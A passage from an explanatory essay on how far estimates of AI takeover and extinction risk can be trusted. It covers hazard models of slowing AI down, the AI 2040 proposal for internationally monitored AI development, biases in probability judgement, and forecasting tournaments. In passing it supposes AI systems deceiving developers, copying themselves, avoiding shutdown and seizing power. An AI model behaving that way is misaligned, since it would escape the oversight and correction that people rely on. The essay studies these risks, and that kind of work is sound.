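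The ten years start when powerful AI arrives, so the estimate doesn't give a calendar date. A 46% chance spread evenly over ten years is a hazard rate of about 6% a year. Christiano thought almost all of the takeover risk would fall within those ten years, so he expected the takeover hazard to drop sharply afterwards.

His estimate depended even more on the assumed effort to avoid takeover than on the horizon. The 15% allowed for the precautions people were likely to take. With no such effort, his estimate was about 50%. If people continued to make no effort indefinitely, it was perhaps 80–90%, provided nothing else went wrong first. Going from 15% to 50% requires slightly more than four times as much cumulative hazard, about the same increase as going from one route to four equal ones.

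Christiano warned that "no effort" is hard to define, since companies would want their products to work properly anyway. He also said that his answers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure. His estimates are better evidence of how one person's answer depends on the question than of the level of risk today, especially after his September 2026 warning about an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

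Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover similarly depend on how much effort goes into preventing it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he put the risk at 7% in a world with the strongest political will to prevent takeover and 75% in a world with almost no dedicated effort.

### Does slowing down reduce the risk?

A slowdown gives people more time to make AI safe, but it can also lengthen the dangerous period. Which effect is larger depends partly on where the danger comes from. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from having an AI system of a given capability in the world, and it builds up for as long as the system exists. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable system with unknown properties. It depends on how far capability advances,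 regardless of how long that takes.

Suppose AI has to advance through ten levels. Each advance adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, and each year adds another 0.02. At one level a year, the total is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is a 39% chance of catastrophe. At half that speed, the advances take twenty years and the total is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, or a 50% chance. Slowing down therefore raises the risk if nobody uses the extra ten years to make AI safer. If safety research in those years halves both hazards, the total falls to 0.35, or a 30% chance. The risk is the same at both speeds if the research cuts both hazards by about 29%.

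Gan builds a more detailed model based on the AI Futures Project's 18-month example. The hazard rate rises from about 0.5% a month at the start to 120% a month at the end. The rate can exceed 100% because it isn't a probability. A rate of 120% sustained for a month would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months, so a month of waiting adds far less risk early on than near the end.

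In one version, a company pauses for a year at the start while its safety researchers keep working. The pause adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, but the research reduces the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce the AI Futures Project's 40%, so this result isn't independent evidence that pauses work. If safety research achieves nothing, a limit on AI research that extends the 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

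An early pause can lower the risk in Gan's model even if researchers learn nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later spends less time with each dangerous system. This assumes that each step is no more dangerous when progress is fast than when it is slow. If people can't keep up with the burst of new systems that the stored-up computing power allows, the pause would raise the risk instead.

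The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for later, when more capable AI can help with alignment and each extra month is more useful. But waiting is also most dangerous then. The best timing depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides at each stage, which Gan notes nobody has measured.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that permanently halting technological progress isn't safe if risky technology already exists, because progress can also bring solutions and make societies rich enough to spend more on safety. In their economic model, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero.

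### A proposal to wait until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deliberate slowdown in detail. In its main scenario, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A is a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast.

In the plan Scott Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the two countries take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips into data centres that each side can inspect. They let AI improve up to a limit that they raise together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Billions of these AI systems work on alignment under close monitoring. Once people are very confident that AI is aligned, perhaps around 2040, they let it control the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons.

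The plan should reduce several risks at once. More time for alignment makes AI takeover less likely, and sharing progress among companies and countries makes it harder for a few people to seize power. A verified agreement also gives each government less reason to attack before its rival gets ahead.

Other hazards last longer. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement collapses, as some arms control treaties have. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, though the START treaties lasted for decades. Inspectors might also miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and the project estimates that a secret programme could use them to reach a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let much smaller groups build dangerous AI. Waiting longer for superintelligence also means facing nuclear war and pandemics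 for longer without its help.

If an agreement to slow AI development collapsed, the world could be worse off than if it had never slowed down. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo explains that countries would restart the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, so everything would happen faster. The plan therefore requires them to destroy data centres built after the agreement if it breaks down. They could give each other kill switches or build the data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

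Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan goes ahead. That estimate requires a fairly durable agreement. If a collapse brought back the 75% risk in the project's full-speed example, the chance of collapse could be at most 20%, even if nothing else went wrong. Over ten years, that is a hazard rate of about 2.2% a year. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance of collapse over the same period would be 39%, and collapse alone would produce a 30% risk of catastrophe.

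A critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the plan leaves another route open, because researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, beyond the reach of inspectors. The critic wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, whereas the plan requires companies to publish it so that outsiders can check their work. Others replied that the plan is also meant to slow algorithmic progress, and one estimated that about 90% of this progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits but worried that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Publishing research could therefore make hidden misalignment less likely but also make it easier for a small group to build dangerous AI.

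The plan estimates only a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the current race continues. If the risk of catastrophe is 60% without the plan and 15% with it, a 5–20% chance that governments adopt it lowers the overall risk to 51–58%.

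## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Nearly every probability in these calculations is somebody's judgement, including the risks of catastrophe with and without Plan A. Some of the errors psychologists have found in such judgements matter especially here, because people can give the same event different probabilities depending on whether they picture it as a chain of steps, a list of alternatives or a single outcome.

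### Why a detailed story seems likely

A series of events can't be more likely than any single event in it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge otherwise, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. They described to 142 undergraduates a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

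The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman told another group that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. Even then, 57% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When asked which option they would bet on, 56% of people chose the feminist bank teller. Experts made the same mistake in their own field. When practising doctors ranked patients' possible symptoms, an average of 91% rated an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

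In a July 1982 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though this required both events to happen.

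The invasion gave the second group a reason for relations to break down. That made the outcome easier to imagine, but it excluded every breakdown with a different cause. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for showing that something could happen, but could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability.

The same problem affects AI 2027. Each detail, such as the committee's 6–4 vote, makes the whole story less likely, even if it makes it more convincing. Similarly, an optimistic account of how inspectors, a treaty and billions of closely monitored AI systems could make superintelligence safe by 2040 may seem more probable than the bare claim that people will somehow manage it. AI Impacts' survey may contain a similar error, since the median researcher gave a higher probability to extinction from uncontrolled AI than to extinction from AI of any kind.

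However, the two answers from Istanbul show only that at least one of them was wrong. The second group may have overrated a good story, or the first group may have given too low a figure because it never thought of Poland. Someone who has never heard a workable account of an AI takeover may likewise have good reason to raise their estimate after reading one, because they have learned of a possible route. They should add that route's probability to their estimate for takeover in general and give the particular story a much lower probability.

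*Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) notes that the conjunction fallacy has appeared consistently over 40 years of studies, but that it affects 80% or more of judgements about some events and very few about others. These experiments therefore don't provide a standard correction for forecasts about AI.

### Chains, alternatives and lists

People also misjudge chains of events when no vivid story is involved. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of the series to be too close to that of its parts, and so overestimated chains, where every event has to happen, and underestimated alternatives, where one is enough.

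Suppose survival requires five independent safeguards to work, and each is 90% likely to. The chance of survival is then 59%, and the chance of catastrophe is 41%. Someone whose estimate falls halfway between the correct 59% and the 90% for each safeguard will put survival at about 75% and catastrophe at about 25%. If catastrophe instead required five independent steps, each 90% likely, the same person would put catastrophe at about 75% when the correct figure was 59%. So people will tend to underrate the danger if Soares is right that survival needs many successes, and to overrate it if catastrophe needs many steps.

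This is consistent with the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes chains look too unlikely, because the two errors come from different procedures. Bar-Hillel's subjects judged a whole series at once. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his steps, which avoids their error, but too much caution at each step can build up and make the final estimate too low.

Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that even with only two alternatives, people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, apparently because they average the two chances. A forecaster who averaged a 20% chance of takeover and a 4% chance of misuse would get 12%, so learning about the second danger would lower her estimate.

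Listing the specific ways an event could happen has the opposite effect. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people judge an event more probable when its description lists specific possibilities, and less probable when the description of the alternative lists them. In one experiment, one group put the chance that a death in the United States has a natural cause at 58%. Another group gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to all other natural causes, a total of 73%.

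*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested this on doctors. One group estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above" for a young woman with abdominal pain, and gave "none of the above" 50%. Another group saw a list with three more named diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". They also gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, 16%, compared with the first group's 31%. *Auditor Probability Judgments* found that splitting a hypothesis into four equivalent parts more than doubled its perceived likelihood among experienced accountants.

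Someone who reads a list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe will therefore probably give a higher estimate than someone who is asked only about "an AI catastrophe". A list of survival stories will probably lower the estimate. This complicates Leonard Dung's proposal to use the first list for a lower bound on the risk and the second for an upper bound. Forgotten routes make the first estimate too low, but listing the others may make it too high.

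A longer list can correct an estimate by reminding people of things they had forgotten, but it can also inflate the estimate. In another of Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments, four groups of doctors each judged how likely a heart patient's survival time was to fall within a different range. The four ranges covered every possibility, but the average answers added up to 164% instead of 100%. Published records showed that every group's answer was too high. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so a forecaster whose estimate rises after she reads a list can't easily tell whether she has corrected an oversight.

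Redelmeier and colleagues recommended comparing possibilities described in similar detail. For AI, that means considering specific ways people could survive alongside specific routes to catastrophe. They also found that when medical students estimated only how likely the heart patient was to die in hospital or to survive, the average answers for the two outcomes added up to 99%. This suggests that asking about a bad outcome doesn't automatically make people overestimate it.

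### Two groups that could not persuade each other

If errors like these explained most of the disagreement about AI, careful people might find them by comparing their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction and have the two groups converge on good estimates.

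The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked in teams, wrote explanations for their forecasts and debated them in online comments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. It couldn't reward accuracy about 2100, so it tested these two skills as possible early signs of reliable forecasting.

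The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Specialists in existential risk gave the highest median of any group, 4.75%. The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about nuclear war and pandemics, but they disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

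The format may be partly to blame. Participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies and struggling to understand hastily written notes. One thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so fewer experts were left to share what they knew.

The sample of experts was also skewed. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. The institute found that participants who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have been better judges, or they may just have known what most people thought.

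Question wording may matter even more for risks this small. In a parallel survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among tournament participants because they had more practice with probabilities or had already formed views. But even a tenfold effect would be almost as large as the gap between the two medians.

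In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the participants had eight weeks and that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments.

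The institute found that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the results pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If that is typical, the two sides may have spent weeks debating individual dangers without discussing whether survival needs one success or many.

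The two groups largely agreed that advanced AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But they differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median forecast was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone would be hard even for advanced AI. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

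The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point, so waiting until 2030 may not settle the argument. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, so a single event could reassure one group without affecting the other.

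### How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. On average, superforecasters had assigned a 9.7% probability to the results that AI achieved on four benchmarks, and experts 24.6%.

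The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should have favoured the experts after this result by 8.6 to 2.3, or 79% to 21%. But across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

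Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change would also be right about human extinction until extinction happened.

Other forecasters did better on AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped to review a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from AI that outperforms people at everything. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close:

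| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on real programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

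The forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected much more public concern than there was. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of how much its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. One unlikely event doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but many forecasters had specifically doubted that AI could give non-experts much help. The OpenAI question is one of the few scored questions about a possible step toward catastrophe.

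In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario. They concluded in February 2026 that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in. OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster than in the scenario, while scores on programming problems had improved more slowly. They judged that most of the events it described, such as coding agents working like employees, were on schedule.

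The February figure depends on how they averaged the results. Weighting each prediction equally, rather than each category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65% of the original pace, the story's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place during 2027. That is a small error for a scenario that many readers found extreme. But the 2025 part of the story was mostly about better products and growing companies, and it contained no test of whether AI systems would deceive their developers or seize power.

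In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

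AI has advanced faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early, though formal validation of the result could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94% by September.

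Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and the results support his own 2025 argument that AGI might arrive by 2030. But the errors are large, and most are in the same direction. He thinks his own forecasts were too low partly because he expected the fast progress that began in 2024 to slow down again. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

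### What this record can show about catastrophe

A forecaster who has underestimated AI's capabilities should probably expect milestones sooner. How much she should raise her estimate of catastrophe depends on why it was low. The sceptics in the 2023 project already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they treated its arrival as certain and changed nothing else, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to at most 0.13%. Their estimate is low almost entirely because of what they expect to happen after powerful AI arrives, which no benchmark has tested.

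The faster pace might still justify changing the second part of the estimate, because people will have less time to prepare. It also counts against the general assumption that the world changes slowly, part of the sceptics' case. But someone who predicts every benchmark correctly could still be wrong about what goals AI systems will have or how governments will respond to an accident.

So far, forecasters' short-term accuracy hasn't shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero. Epoch AI found that survey respondents who expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate on the survey's questions as those who expected it later. A commenter on the tournament results noted that some forecasters with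 especially strong records, including the group Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster does, though he acknowledged this was a very small sample.

Forecasts of extinction are also hard to check against events, because nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, and we learn only slowly from survival which forecasters are right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years, another gives 0.1%, and you trust them equally. If humanity survives the decade, your trust in the first should fall only from 50% to 47%, because the first had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%.

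Forecasts of intermediate events can help more. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. Questions about whether AI systems resist shutdown, or whether governments restrict AI after a serious accident, would be more useful for judging the second stage. Even a perfect record on those questions would not directly test forecasts of the last step, from a serious loss of control to one that people can't reverse.

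### Are the probabilities meaningful at all?

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, thinks the estimates can't be trusted. Writing in September in response to Evan Hubinger's forecast, she calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Estimates of the chance of rain tomorrow draw on physics and centuries of weather data, and estimates of the chance of dying in a plane crash draw on more than 100 years of aviation records. AI has never caused human extinction, so forecasters have nothing comparable to calculate from. She argues that the extinction estimates rest on the reputations of the people who give them.

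Shendruk quotes a similar argument from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of existential risk from AI "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their guesses more credible than anyone else's. Freitas-Groff's attempt to find a base rate supports their argument, because his answers varied more than a thousandfold depending on which past cases he used, and no data can settle which cases are right.

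Percentages can also seem more precise than forecasters intend, and readers may not notice when a writer restates them with a different meaning. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's forecast for the next decade but then describes it as a forecast for 2030, which would make it much more alarming.

Parts of her case go too far. She says studies show that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, but in the Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters were far more accurate on short-term questions than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them near the bottom 3% of participants. She also says that combining baseless numbers just produces another baseless number, but on the same questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. Combining forecasts cancels out errors that differ from person to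 person but not errors that everyone shares, and the record on AI progress suggests that forecasters share quite a few errors.

A probability can be meaningful even when data is lacking. If someone gives extinction 10% and existential catastrophe 5%, at least one of the figures is wrong, because extinction is a kind of existential catastrophe. Describing the risks as "a real danger" and "a serious concern" would have hidden the mistake. But consistency is a weak test, because a forecaster can pass it with an estimate of 0.1% or of 50%.

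Shendruk also worries that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud and blackmail with fake images. One database has recorded more than 1,600 incidents of harm or near harm. That may be a good reason to give those harms more attention, but a forecast could distract people from them and still be accurate.

The main reply to the critics is that people have to act before better evidence arrives. Redelmeier and colleagues accepted in their study of doctors' mistakes that subjective estimates are sometimes necessary, even though they are often wrong. A doctor has to decide whether to order a scan, and a government has to decide whether to restrict AI even if it refuses to estimate the risk. If it does nothing, it acts as though the risk were too small to justify restrictions.

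Some decisions don't require much accuracy. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, whatever that risk is, and a government considers a catastrophe 10,000 times as bad as the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth its cost if

risk × 0.1 × 10,000 > 1,

which is true for any risk above 0.1%. The 2023 sceptics, at 0.12%, should narrowly support it, and so should the worried group at 20%. If the precaution cost 100 times as much, the risk would have to be above 10%, and the two groups would disagree about what to do.

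This reply works best for cheap precautions. It still depends on guesses about how much the precaution would reduce the risk and how bad a catastrophe would be. If those guesses are large enough, almost any risk above zero could justify almost any cost. Needing an estimate also doesn't make it reliable. When Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students a case that listed one possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When the case listed four more, 32% did, although nothing about the patient had changed.
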